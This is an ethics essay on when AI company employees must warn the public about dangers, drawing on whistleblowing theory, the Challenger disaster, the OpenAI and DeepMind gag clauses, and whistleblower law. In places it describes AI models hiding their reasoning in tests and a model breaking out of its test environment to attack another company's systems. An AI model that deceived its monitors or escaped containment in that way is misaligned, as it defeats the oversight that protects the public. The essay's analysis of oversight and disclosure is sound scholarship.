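When a company fails to tell people what it should, the duty doesn't automatically pass to its staff. If a builder owes you £50 and refuses to pay, his receptionist doesn't have to pay you instead. But she shouldn't tell you he is out when he is in the back office. A company can keep a danger secret only if the people who know about it stay quiet, so an employee's silence is part of how it withholds the information. This is clearest for staff whose job is to reassure outsiders.

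Suppose a technician found the crack in the dam and reported it, but nobody has told the villagers. He should first ask the company to warn them, because it may be about to do so. If it refuses, he should go to the government inspectors, who can order it to lower the water. But if he has good reason to think neither will warn the villagers in time, he has to warn them himself, because they have a right to the information and now depend on him for it. If water is already pouring through the crack, he should skip these steps and warn the villagers immediately.

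He only has to tell the villagers what they need to know that nobody else is telling them. He doesn't take on the rest of the company's duties, such as answering every question about the dam or arranging for the villagers to move.

AI staff can follow the same order, but it is harder to say when telling an official is enough. If a model has found a security flaw in a hospital's computers, the hospital and the authorities can fix it, and the public can wait for the details. If the danger comes from the race to build superintelligence, no single government agency can fix it. People need the information to decide whether to allow the race to continue, and they won't get it from a confidential report.

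*Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) gives an example of information that a company had not disclosed. Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years and resigned because he had lost faith that AI companies would make responsible decisions on their own. He told a US Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024 that OpenAI publicly claimed to take security seriously but had not prioritized it. He said that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4.

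This was a good thing to warn people about, because Saunders knew it from his own work, it contradicted what the company was telling the public, and he described the problem without explaining how to exploit it. His prediction that companies could plausibly build AI able to do most jobs in as little as three years is weaker evidence, like other insiders' forecasts. He also criticised OpenAI for repeatedly putting releases ahead of rigorous testing, and feared it would miss dangerous abilities in future models.

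His warning might still have been needed under the California law. OpenAI now has to publish how it secures unreleased models, and it could be fined for misleading people about this. But it wouldn't have to report a security hole that nobody had used. An employee who found one today could still be among the few people able to reveal it.

Saunders told the senators that if an organisation's technology imposes significant risks on everyone, the public and scientists "must be involved" in deciding how to avoid or reduce them. This goes beyond informing the public and is close to Hansson's view that people should help to shape the options. A good warning would then have to describe the alternatives as well as the danger, because people need to know about both to take part in the decision.

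The Right to Warn letter, which Saunders attached to his testimony, also accepted that staff should go to the public last, provided they have an adequate anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. These conditions cover when staff may speak publicly, but they also help to show when staff must. An employee with no other way to get a serious warning to the people at risk can't excuse her silence by saying that warning them was somebody else's job.

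The chief executive decides what the developer publishes, so he is responsible from the start for carrying out its duty to inform the public, whether or not anyone else has failed to do so. He should publish a plain account of the risks, including those from unreleased models, and withhold only details that would make the risks worse.

The duty will often pass first to the safety researcher. If the developer's public report leaves out a dangerous failure that he found, and neither the developer nor the authorities will correct it, he should tell the public that the report is misleading. The engineer usually has less to add, but if the company reassures the public while hiding that most of her colleagues are frightened, she can correct this with a one-sentence statement.

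This right gives the professor no duties at the moment, because she doesn't decide what the developer builds or help it keep secrets, and everything she knows is already public. People may complain that she hasn't warned them about what her method led to, but she hasn't withheld information from them.

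## Do theories of whistleblowing ground the duty in harm, complicity or accountability?

Since about 1980, philosophers have argued over when employees must blow the whistle, usually with engineers and officials in mind. Richard De George grounds the duty in the harm that speaking out would prevent, Michael Davis in the employee's own part in wrongdoing, and Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola in the accountability that comes with the employee's position. Outsiders can prevent harm too, so only the last two grounds seem likely to support a special duty.

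The space shuttle *Challenger* case is a good test of harm, complicity and accountability as grounds for the duty, because the shuttle's engineers had two chances to speak publicly and one engineer, Roger Boisjoly, took the second.

### Before and after the launch

On the night before the launch, Thiokol engineers worried about the booster seals told NASA by teleconference not to launch below 53°F (about 12°C). *Engineering practice and engineering ethics* recounts that NASA managers challenged their analysis and complained that Thiokol was in effect introducing new launch criteria on the eve of the flight. When Thiokol's managers gave in, the engineers didn't contact the press or the crew.

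Boisjoly had a second chance to speak up after the seven astronauts had died, and he told the presidential commission investigating the disaster how managers had overruled the engineers. According to Santa Clara University's *Occidental Engineering Case Study Part 7*, Thiokol treated him as a traitor and eventually put him on permanent leave for speaking publicly about its part in the disaster.

### De George's five conditions

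De George offered a "rule of thumb" for engineers who think a product is unsafe, which Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes. It has five conditions:

1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. The engineers have told their superiors about their concerns.
3. If their immediate superiors don't deal with the problem, they have tried every channel inside the company, including the board of directors.
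4. They have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company's policy is wrong.
5. There is strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm.

Engineers are permitted to go public if the first three conditions hold, but they have a duty to do so only if the last two hold as well.

TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* gives a less strict version. Employees need to use only as many internal channels as is reasonable, given the danger to others and themselves. They can rely on evidence they could get but don't yet have. They need only good reason to believe that going public will probably prevent the harm without unreasonable sacrifice.

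By the night before the launch, Boisjoly had told his superiors about a deadly danger, but he could hardly have called a board meeting before morning. Under the strict version he wasn't even permitted to call a newspaper, whereas under the softer one he was, because he had done all he reasonably could inside the company.

It is less clear that he had a duty to ring one. He had evidence from earlier flights, but NASA's managers had heard the engineers' case and weren't convinced. They were under pressure to launch, so they weren't impartial, but the explosion doesn't prove that an impartial observer would have sided with Boisjoly. TU Delft's *The Challenger launch decision* points out that no space flight is absolutely safe, so a justifiable launch could still end in disaster through bad luck.

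Boisjoly would have struggled even more with the fifth condition. He had one night to find a journalist who would believe him, and NASA would have had to react in time. On De George's view, Boisjoly probably had no duty to go public. He might have done better by calling a senior NASA official. The commission found that the officials who made the final decision didn't know that Thiokol had first advised against launching, or that its engineers still objected.

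De George's second and third conditions apply only to insiders. A journalist with the same documents could have published them immediately, whereas Boisjoly had to take his concerns to his managers first. So in De George's theory, working for the company only restricts how employees may act on the general duty to prevent harm, and doesn't give them an extra reason to warn the public.

### Davis's three paradoxes

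Davis thinks that De George's theory doesn't fit what we know about whistleblowers. He describes three paradoxes.

The paradox of burden is that the theory treats whistleblowing rather like an easy rescue, but whistleblowers usually suffer heavily for it. Boisjoly, for example, had a family to support and, at his age, little prospect of finding another job if Thiokol fired him, according to a teaching case from Texas A&M University (2017).

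The paradox of missing harm is that some whistleblowers reveal a wrong without preventing any harm. When Boisjoly testified, the crew were already dead, but he could still prevent a false official record of the decision to launch. Davis thought we could call such a record a harm only by stretching the word to mean little more than "moral wrong".

The paradox of failure is that whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm they are worried about. If most of them fail, the next one rarely has good reason to expect success, so under the fifth condition almost nobody has a duty to blow the whistle.

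In *On complicity theory*, Kline (2006) defends the older view. He argues that its supposed paradoxes come from misunderstanding it or from misreading well-known cases such as *Challenger* and the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision.

Kline seems right about missing harm, at least in Boisjoly's case. NASA intended to keep flying shuttles, and an honest account of how managers had overruled the engineers could help protect later crews. The paradox is harder to dismiss when a whistleblower reveals something that is over and won't happen again.

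De George also has an answer to the paradox of burden. On the softer version, people have a duty only if they can prevent the harm without unreasonable sacrifice, so whistleblowers who ruin themselves may have done more than they had to. But this answer makes the paradox of failure worse. If employees have a duty only when they will probably succeed and won't suffer much, hardly any of them will ever have one.

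### Staying out of a wrong

Davis thought the duty to blow the whistle should "derive from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm", as Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* quotes him. Whistleblowers are usually deeply involved in what they reveal, and they speak up so as not to be part of it. Like Christopher Kutz, he cares about who took part, but he is more specific about what they have to do. Kenyon, in *Repercussions and responsibility*, paraphrases his six conditions for a duty:

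1. The employee knows about the problem because of her involvement in the organisation.
2. She belongs to it voluntarily.
3. She believes that what it is doing is morally wrong.
4. She believes that her involvement contributes to the wrong, and that it will probably continue if she doesn't report it.
5. She has good reason for both beliefs.
6. Both beliefs are true.

The whistleblower needs good reasons for her beliefs, and those beliefs must be true. She doesn't need to expect success or have documents that would persuade a stranger.

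This fits Boisjoly's testimony well. He knew about the decision because he worked on the seals and had been in the meeting. If Thiokol gave the commission a misleading account and he said nothing, his silence would have helped make that account believable. He had a duty to correct it even if no other shuttle ever flew.

Davis's theory is less decisive about the night before the launch. Jerry Mason, a senior manager at Thiokol, later defended the decision partly by saying that the engineers hadn't been unanimous. If experts honestly disagreed about the danger, it is harder to call going ahead a wrong rather than a mistake. But Boisjoly recalled Mason asking whether he was the only one who wanted to fly, which suggests that nobody else had yet supported launching. Overruling nearly all the experts on a question of life and death looks much more like a wrong than choosing between two equal camps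 does.

Kline's main objection is that Davis can't explain why governments and the public encourage and protect whistleblowers, even though whistleblowing can damage a company's reputation, lose its shareholders money and put its employees out of work. If the point of speaking up were to avoid one's own complicity in wrongdoing, it would be hard to see why taxpayers should care about it.

This is a good objection to a theory of why we have whistleblowing laws, but a weaker one to a theory of why individuals should speak. Courts protect witnesses because trials need evidence. But a witness who promised to tell the truth ought to do so partly because he promised, even if the court would reach the right verdict without him. Similarly, the public can protect whistleblowers because they prevent harm, while a particular whistleblower speaks because she helped do something wrong.

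### Reporting as part of the job

De George and Davis both picture an individual who breaks with her organisation. In *Theories of whistleblowing*, Ceva and Bocchiola (2019) call this view of whistleblowing as a last resort "Extrema Ratio" and distinguish it from a "Deontic" view, which treats whistleblowing as an ordinary duty within an organisation. They think the two views are useful together.

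On Bocchiola and Ceva's theory, people who hold an office must be able to account for how they and their colleagues use its powers. Suppose a tax inspector notices that her colleagues are cancelling their friends' debts. She has a duty to report it, even if she never handled those debts herself, because she shares responsibility for how the tax office works. *Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within* (2021) describes whistleblowing as one way officeholders examine their institution and correct its faults.

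Ceva and Bocchiola's *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* treats whistleblowing as a duty, rather than a heroic act, only in its institutional form. An individual act of dissent can be praiseworthy, but it is not a duty. The book discusses Edward Snowden, who leaked files about American surveillance, and Chelsea Manning, who leaked military and diplomatic documents.

The theory explains much of what went wrong with *Challenger*. The engineers' objections never reached the people who made the final decision. NASA and its contractor needed a routine way to pass them on, so that a worried engineer didn't have to choose between obeying his manager and calling a newspaper. The theory also explains Boisjoly's testimony, since he was giving an official inquiry an account of a decision he had taken part in. He worked for a private company, but it built boosters for a public agency.

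*Whistleblowing and Complicity in Normative Theorizing on Political Corruption* (2023) criticises a closely related theory, which Ceva developed with Maria Paola Ferretti, and argues that disclosure should remain a last resort rather than become a common way of holding people accountable. This is convincing for disclosure to the press, which could harm innocent people if the employee is mistaken, but much less so for a report to an internal safety board. NASA would have been better off if such reports had been routine.

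### Is whistleblowing beyond duty?

A fourth view is that whistleblowing is supererogatory, meaning that it is good but not a duty. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, explains that this view is tempting because organisations demote, bully and fire whistleblowers, and some end up in prison. Similarly, we admire a stranger who runs into a burning house, but we don't usually blame the people who stay outside.

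However, this makes the duty depend on how badly an employer behaves. On this view, Boisjoly's testimony was heroic because Thiokol punished him for it, and would have been a duty if Thiokol had thanked him. A company could then free its staff from the duty by threatening them. It is more natural to think that the threat makes the duty harder to carry out, and sometimes excuses people who fail to do so.

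How much whistleblowers suffer also varies a good deal from person to person. Kenyon argues that people with more privilege, in society and at work, have a greater duty to blow the whistle because they are likely to suffer less for it. Her proposal is more plausible than calling all whistleblowing supererogatory. What whistleblowers suffer matters less on Davis's theory than on De George's, since people who take part in a wrong have to bear more than bystanders.

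### A lawful training run

Suppose the engineer's company is about to begin its largest training run yet. The run is legal, and the company has published the safety framework that California requires. She thinks there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the new model will escape the company's control and kill everyone, or 8 million expected deaths. Two smaller models sometimes hid their reasoning in tests, and the larger of the two did so more often. Her managers have listened to her, but they think the test results have an innocent explanation.

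De George's first condition is that the product *will* do serious harm, and the researcher thinks it almost certainly won't. But this wording is too strict. Boisjoly didn't know that the shuttle would explode, only that the danger was too great. If we change "will do" to "has a serious chance of doing", the researcher meets the condition.

She has met the second condition by telling her managers. She has to go further to meet the third, probably to the board. This is easier for her than it was for Boisjoly because a large training run takes months. If the board ignores her, De George would permit her to go public.

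The theory doesn't give her a duty, mainly because she doesn't meet the fourth condition. She has test results, but no documents that would convince an impartial observer that the run is too dangerous. Experts who have studied the risk for years disagree enormously about it, and evidence from two suspicious models can't resolve that disagreement.

One fix is to change what the AI engineer has to prove. After the Challenger disaster, Boisjoly complained that NASA had expected the engineers to prove that the launch was unsafe, when they normally had to prove that it was safe. The AI engineer can't prove that the training run will end badly, but she may be able to prove that two models hid their reasoning, that the company has no reliable way to detect this in a larger one, and that it is going ahead anyway. An impartial observer could check these claims and reasonably conclude that the company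 should have to explain itself before it continues.

Kumar and Santoro support part of this repair in *A Justification of Whistleblowing*. They consider the objection that officials who reveal government secrets never know the whole story. They reply that everyone who chooses under uncertainty has incomplete information, so requiring complete information would be too strict. But they would allow people to disclose only information that they believe is true and have adequate evidence for. They are stricter on this point than De George, whose three conditions for permission don't mention evidence. Under their rule, the engineer could disclose the test results, but she would have to present her figure of one in 1,000 as her own estimate.

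The fifth condition is also hard for her to meet, because the company might ignore her and a competitor could start a similar run. But the condition seems badly suited to dangers this large. Suppose she had a 20% chance of preventing the catastrophe. Her warning would save 1.6 million lives in expectation, but she would have no duty to give it, because it would probably fail. Another engineer with a 60% chance of saving one factory worker could have a duty to speak up. We can repair the condition by requiring a lower chance of success when the harm is larger, but then De George's theory is little more than the general duty of rescue with a rule about trying one's managers first.

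De George wrote that the last two conditions "have to be fulfilled" for a duty. Davis read the theory's conditions as sufficient for a duty but perhaps not necessary. If Davis is right, the engineer could still have a duty on some other ground, even though she doesn't meet those two conditions.

### Is the training run wrong?

The engineer meets Davis's first two conditions because she knows about the run through her work and chose the job. The professor meets neither, because she has never belonged to the company.

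The engineer meets the third condition only if she believes the run is wrong. A colleague might agree with her about the danger but still think the run is right, because a more careless competitor would otherwise build the model first. Davis's theory would require nothing of him, which is odd, since his work puts the public in the same danger as hers does.

The fourth condition seems to hold while she is looking after the run. Resigning quietly might not change that, because the company would still use systems she had built. Similarly, Boisjoly couldn't have escaped responsibility for a misleading account by resigning the day before the hearing, because Thiokol could still have used his earlier work to support it.

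The theory breaks down at its fifth and sixth conditions. The researcher needs to be right that the run is wrong, not just have good reason to think so. Whether she is right depends on whether the model's benefits justify a one-in-1,000 risk of killing everyone, not on whether the catastrophe happens. Many people think the benefits obviously don't justify that risk, but the law permits the run and her managers sincerely disagree. In cases of fraud, by contrast, nearly everyone who knows the facts agrees that the conduct is wrong.

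The most promising repair is to locate the wrong in what the company hides rather than in the training itself. If the company has told the public that its monitoring is reliable, and its own tests suggest otherwise, it is misleading people about a danger to their lives, which is wrong even if a well-informed public would accept the run. The engineer's silence helps the company mislead them, so Davis's theory gives her a duty to correct what the company has said. She has no such duty if the company has already published her test results and explained honestly why it is going ahead.

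If we dropped wrongdoing from the theory and said that people have to warn others of any serious danger they help to create, the duty would cover the engineer and the colleague who thinks the run is right. But the theory would no longer be about complicity in wrongdoing, and we don't need a theory of complicity to explain why the woman who broke a bottle on the cycle path has to warn others.

### Does the engineer hold an office?

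The tax inspector has powers that the public gave her for a purpose, and she can judge her colleagues by whether they serve it. The engineer's powers come from a private company rather than a public mandate, and her managers could say that she is accountable to them. The company also hasn't broken a rule that she could help it follow. Her warning would be an individual act of dissent, which Ceva and Bocchiola think can be praiseworthy but isn't a duty.

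One could reply that an AI company has more power over people's lives than most tax offices, and that people with this much power should answer to the public, whoever employs them. This is a good reason to want AI companies to be accountable, but it doesn't establish what each employee has to do. A chemical plant can also kill its neighbours, and we don't usually think everyone who works there holds a public office.

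A narrower fix relies on the company's published safety framework, which gives outsiders and staff a standard to hold the company to. Suppose the company promises in the framework to investigate signs of deception before it trains a larger model. If it skips the investigation, staff who know have a fault to report, much as the tax inspector does. The safety researcher has the clearest duty because he helps to carry out the framework, while the engineer may never have had responsibility for it.

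This repair does not help the engineer if the framework is too weak and the company follows it exactly. A government could give her something closer to an office by requiring staff on large training runs to report serious safety concerns to a regulator. She would then have a role duty to report her test results even if her managers thought them harmless, but she would owe the report to the regulator before the public. Bocchiola and Ceva want an institution's own members to do most of the overseeing, so even a repaired version of their theory supports a public warning mainly when those reports get no proper answer.

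## Can confidentiality, loyalty or personal cost defeat the duty?

A duty to warn is pro tanto, meaning that other considerations can outweigh it. An AI researcher who keeps quiet might say that she promised to keep secrets, that she owes her colleagues loyalty, or that she would lose too much by speaking up.

Kumar and Santoro, who write mainly about government secrets, take confidentiality and loyalty seriously as excuses. An employee agrees to an organisation's rules when she joins, and her colleagues may not approve of what she reveals. Kumar and Santoro think she should use the organisation's procedure if it has one that can deal with her concern, but that going outside the organisation can be legitimate when no such procedure exists or when the procedure stops anyone from fixing the problem.

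### What a promise of secrecy covers

Most of what AI staff promise to keep secret is worth keeping secret. The engineer knows how her company trains its models, and if she published the method, less careful developers could copy it. The company also has an ordinary interest in keeping its research from competitors.

Some promises are void from the start because of their content. A hit man who decides not to kill someone doesn't owe his client an apology. A promise never to tell a village that its well is poisoned would be void for the same reason.

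AI companies ask staff to sign a broad clause covering whatever they learn at work, usually before they know of any danger. This is like promising a host not to go into his study. A guest who has promised this may still go in to put out a fire, because neither of them was thinking of fires and no decent host would hold her to it, but she shouldn't read his letters while she is there. Similarly, a researcher may reveal what is needed to warn of a danger, but should keep the rest confidential.

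It is more plausible that the engineer's agreement is valid but doesn't extend to hiding grave dangers than that the whole agreement is void. If it were void, she could publish anything she liked, yet the company's good reasons for secrecy still apply when it also has something to hide. Under a valid but limited agreement, she may reveal that a safeguard failed, but not the training method, and she should normally ask the company to publish the result first.

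Employees need good evidence of danger before they break a promise of confidentiality. They can't get out of a promise they have come to dislike just by persuading themselves that something is dangerous. A failed test that an engineer has seen for herself can justify breaking a confidence, but her personal forecast of extinction is much too uncertain to justify publishing company documents.

But confidentiality is rarely a good reason to say nothing, even though it is often a good reason to leave out details. A researcher can give a forecast without disclosing documents. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate that way, and Coxon told the public what his colleagues feared while refusing to disclose the figures behind Anthropic's chart.

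### What loyalty requires

The engineer's colleagues have confided in her, and some of them could lose their jobs if the company suffers. She should raise a problem with them before raising it in public, leave out names that don't matter, and avoid making their work sound worse than it is. She can do all of this and still warn the public.

Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, tried to change the company's policy on military AI before he left. In his essay *why i left google deepmind*, he says he sent a proposal to Demis Hassabis, then chief executive, who passed it to senior policy staff. Nothing came of it, and Google signed a deal with the Pentagon that managers had insisted it wouldn't sign. According to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*, Turner resigned in June 2026 and published his account in July. Google says its military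 agreements restrict mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but Turner thinks the contract lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for both. Turner had given his employer a chance to respond, so loyalty could hardly require him to keep quiet after that, whoever is right about the contract.

Some people think loyalty to a safety-minded company also serves the public. If the safety researcher embarrasses the most careful developer, its customers and recruits may go to a less careful one. Suppose again that the risk of extinction is 10% with the careful company and 12% without it. If the researcher's warning made the company one percentage point more likely to collapse, it would raise the risk of extinction by 0.02 percentage points. That amounts to 1.6 million expected deaths, compared with the 80 expected lives that the engineer's blog post was supposed to save.

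However, these two figures depend on very different audiences. A blog post that hardly anyone reads won't bring down a company, and a warning that could bring one down would probably also reach governments that can regulate every company. The argument for silence works only if the warning badly hurts the careful company and achieves little else.

The safety researcher can reduce this harm by warning about the whole industry. Coxon criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic, and rivals signed "Pacing the Frontier" together, so neither warning gave customers an obvious reason to switch to a more careless developer.

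Staff at several companies can also believe that their own company is the most careful. Most of them must be wrong, and if they all keep quiet for this reason, the public gets no warning from any of them. Loyalty is a bad reason to protect a reputation for safety that the company no longer deserves, because people may be relying on that reputation. It is a better reason not to publicise a flaw when the company is already fixing it.

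### Two million dollars

A confidentiality agreement protects information, so people can usually keep to it and still say that they are frightened. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of an employer, sometimes for life, and could stop them from saying even that. Such a clause is harder to defend, because a company has a fair claim to keep its training methods secret but no claim to be free from honest criticism.

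Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and safety at OpenAI for two years and resigned in April 2024, worried that the company was neglecting safety in its hurry to build more powerful AI. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, OpenAI had been pressing people who left to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, and the agreement barred those who signed from mentioning that it existed. Kokotajlo refused, risking equity that news outlets valued at between $1.7 million and $2 million. He said it was about 85% of his family's net worth.

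On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox published an investigation into the agreements. The next day Sam Altman announced that OpenAI wouldn't cancel anyone's vested equity. He said he hadn't known about the provision that allowed it to, although Vox reported evidence that OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, had approved it. The company later told former staff that it had never cancelled any vested equity. It dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit agreement and released people who had signed, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. So Kokotajlo appears to have kept both his equity and his freedom to criticise OpenAI, though he was still bound by the promise of confidentiality he made when he joined.

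AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed these agreements. Many former employees stood to lose a great deal of money by criticising OpenAI, so anyone who noticed how few did so might have wrongly concluded that the others had no complaints. The rule against mentioning the agreement made this mistake hard to correct.

Kokotajlo wrote that he wasn't yet sure what he wanted to say but wanted to keep his "ability to criticize the company in the future". This suggests that people who may one day have to warn the public have an earlier duty not to sell their ability to do so. If they do sell it, the contract doesn't excuse their silence later, just as a lifeguard paid to keep quiet all summer isn't excused from raising the alarm when someone starts drowning.

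Kumar and Santoro suggest judging a whistleblower's intent by whether she expects to lose more than she gains. Kokotajlo passes this test easily. But the test is better evidence of motive than of whether a warning is true, and it would be odd if protecting whistleblowers from losses made their disclosures harder to justify.

People can also reduce the risk of speaking by staying anonymous. The political theorist Rahul Sagar objects that officials who leak secrets should identify themselves so that the public can examine their motives. Kumar and Santoro reply that an anonymous disclosure is better than silence, provided that it serves the public interest and the person has proper evidence. Fear of retaliation is therefore a better excuse for the engineer to withhold her name than to stay silent.

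Speaking out doesn't always harm a person's career as much as people fear. Of those who signed the Right to Warn letter by name, Neel Nanda still leads a team at Google DeepMind, and William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler now work at Anthropic. These cases are encouraging, but people who expected to find good jobs afterwards were probably more willing to sign by name.

### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

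In October 2026 it became public that Google DeepMind had a similar clause in some of its British contracts. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned on 20 October and told the BBC that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) makes clear that she left over military contracts, not fears of an AI catastrophe. But the same clause could silence people who do have those fears.

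Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also just resigned, posted the clause from an agreement he signed in 2024. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for legally protected whistleblowing. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, he had formally raised this with Google in September without result. After Liguori's interview, current staff found the clause in their own contracts, and dozens discussed it on an internal messaging platform.

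On 30 October a Google executive told staff the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who leave. A few days later, a spokesperson said new hires' contracts no longer restricted criticism after they left. But Google hasn't changed existing contracts, so people who signed them have to rely on the executive's promise. The new terms also don't let anyone criticise Google while working there. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that current staff want Google to remove the clause from their contracts too.

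They have reason to want more than a promise. Liguori had been prepared for Google to fire her, but she told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that the risk of "being sued by Google is different". Someone who loses her job can look for another, but few people can afford a long court case against one of the world's richest companies.

Outsiders were unlikely to spot the problem. According to AIWI, the AI Safety Index, which grades AI companies, gave Google seven out of ten in January 2026 on whether its secrecy and non-disparagement agreements leave staff free to report safety problems. Kirsch had signed his agreement two years earlier.

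### What British law protects

Under section 43J of the UK's Employment Rights Act 1996, a term in a worker's agreement with her employer is void in so far as it would prevent her from making a "protected disclosure". As IBTimes UK explains, this is a disclosure of information that she reasonably believes is in the public interest and tends to show certain kinds of failure. These include crimes, breaches of legal duties and dangers to health and safety, so she may be protected even if nobody has broken the law.

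The section removes the part of the agreement that would stop a protected disclosure and leaves the rest in place. It applies whether or not the contract mentions it, so Google couldn't have avoided it by leaving out the exception that Kirsch wanted. But a researcher who reads only her contract may not know this. One DeepMind employee told the Washington Post, "If it's not enforceable then the reason is to basically intimidate people."

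Section 43J is less useful for a general warning. A researcher who reveals that a model escaped from a test gives information that tends to show a danger, but if she says only that she thinks AI could kill everyone, a tribunal might decide that she has given an opinion and hardly any information. The Act also sets stricter conditions for telling the press than for telling an employer or a regulator. It therefore gives the least clear protection to general warnings, which reveal no secrets but are what a non-disparagement clause most clearly forbids.

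### Lawful dangers in America

In the United States, researchers have less protection when they warn about a danger that is legal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that there is no single federal whistleblower law. One statute protects people who reveal a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only if they work for the federal government. Laws for private companies mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and most state laws protect only reports of illegal acts, though New York's is an exception.

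These laws don't cover much of what AI staff worry about, as the Right to Warn letter noted, because training a very dangerous model can be legal. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model might break out of its test environment and reach another company's systems, as one did in July 2026. It is unclear whether any law would have protected her if she had told the government beforehand. After the break-in, she could have reported something that looked illegal, but that would have been too late to help the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked.

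Legislators often ban things only after they have gone wrong. Congress passed major laws protecting financial whistleblowers after the collapse of Enron and the crash of 2008. Legislators can't wait for the worst AI disaster before acting, so the law has to protect people who report dangers that are not yet illegal.

California's SB 53 protects some staff who report a substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. But the law's high threshold for a catastrophic risk leaves out smaller dangers. It also covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing serious safety risks, so it would protect a safety researcher but probably not an engineer. And it protects reports to managers and the authorities, but not to newspapers.

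Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect contractors and current and former employees of AI companies who report security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. The bill would make secrecy agreements unenforceable against these reports and let people who suffer retaliation claim double back pay.

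Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to get it through the Senate in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Lawmakers were still arguing over what to put in that bill at the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If neither the whistleblower bill nor the amendment passes before the new Congress meets in January, Grassley will have to reintroduce his bill.

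Congress could also weaken existing protections. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. One of its sponsors has since been rewriting it to override only state laws that are less strict.

Even Grassley's standard suits a failed test better than a forecast. A one-in-ten chance of extinction is a substantial danger, but a researcher who can't explain how or when it would happen may struggle to show that the danger is specific.

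### How much each ground can ask

We can compare the grounds for a duty to warn by asking whether each could have required Kokotajlo to risk 85% of his family's wealth.

Profiting from AI can't create a duty to warn the public, because profit isn't a reason to warn anybody. But it does make the fear of losing shares a worse excuse for staying silent if a researcher has a duty on some other ground.

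The duty of easy rescue can require an afternoon's work and some awkward conversations with a manager. Singer's strong version could require far more, but a duty limited to moderate sacrifice could not require someone to give up most of their family's savings.

A duty based on knowledge can require more when nobody else can give the warning. The woman who finds the collapsed bridge should stand in the rain all night if she has to, because otherwise the next driver will die. Similarly, an employee who alone knows of a dangerous flaw should risk her promotion, and perhaps her job if people could die soon. But she only happened to find the flaw, so it is hard to believe she owes strangers nearly everything she has.

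The public's right to know usually demands about as much of an employee whose company has failed to give a warning. It demands more if she would have to lie to keep her job. A press officer should resign rather than tell people that a model is safe when she knows it isn't, because she would be helping to deceive them about a danger to their lives.

A professional role can require someone to risk his job even if nobody asks him to lie. A safety researcher agrees to look for danger, and the company pays him to do it, as a fire brigade pays firefighters to go into burning buildings. But he doesn't agree to give back years of pay to keep his right to speak.

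Contributing to the danger is the most demanding ground, and the only one that could plausibly require a sacrifice as large as Kokotajlo's. People who knowingly create a danger should bear the burden of it, so a researcher who has spent years training dangerous models should probably give up even a large share of her vested equity rather than promise to stay silent for life. But even this ground can require only so much of her, especially if her children would bear part of the cost.

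Kokotajlo worked on governance and forecasting, so he had probably contributed much less to the danger than the engineer. He seems to have risked more than his duty to the public required.

### Does legal protection create a duty?

Suppose Congress passes Grassley's bill, and the engineer can now report a dangerous training run with much less fear of losing her job. Before, it was permissible for her to report it, but she could reasonably say that the risk to her job was too great. The law may now seem to have turned her permission into a duty.

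Legal protection for researchers who speak out creates a duty to warn in one sense, since a protected researcher may now be wrong to stay silent. But her reason to speak doesn't come from the law, just as a swimmer's reason to save a drowning child doesn't come from being able to swim. Without a ground for the duty, legal protection would make no difference. A law that let everyone safely criticise their former employers wouldn't oblige a retired canteen cook to criticise his.

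Protection therefore matters most for the duty of easy rescue. If the engineer could speak in her own name without losing much, this duty would require her to do more than sign a joint letter. Protection makes less difference to her duty as a contributor, because that duty already requires her to speak at some risk to her career.

Legal protection also rarely prevents all the harm to an employee who speaks up. Double back pay doesn't help much during years in court, and she first has to prove why her company fired her. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for an unrelated reason, which she disputes. Neither outsiders nor colleagues who are thinking of speaking up can easily tell who is right.

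American laws mostly protect reports to employers and officials. A researcher who can safely tell a regulator has less excuse for telling nobody, so these laws strengthen a duty to report more than a duty to warn the public.

Google's promise not to enforce its clause matters more for public warnings. If people who have left DeepMind believe the promise, fear of a lawsuit no longer excuses them from saying what they think AI might do. Current employees still have a better excuse, because Google hasn't promised that they can keep their jobs if they criticise it.

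## Do leaders owe more than ordinary researchers?

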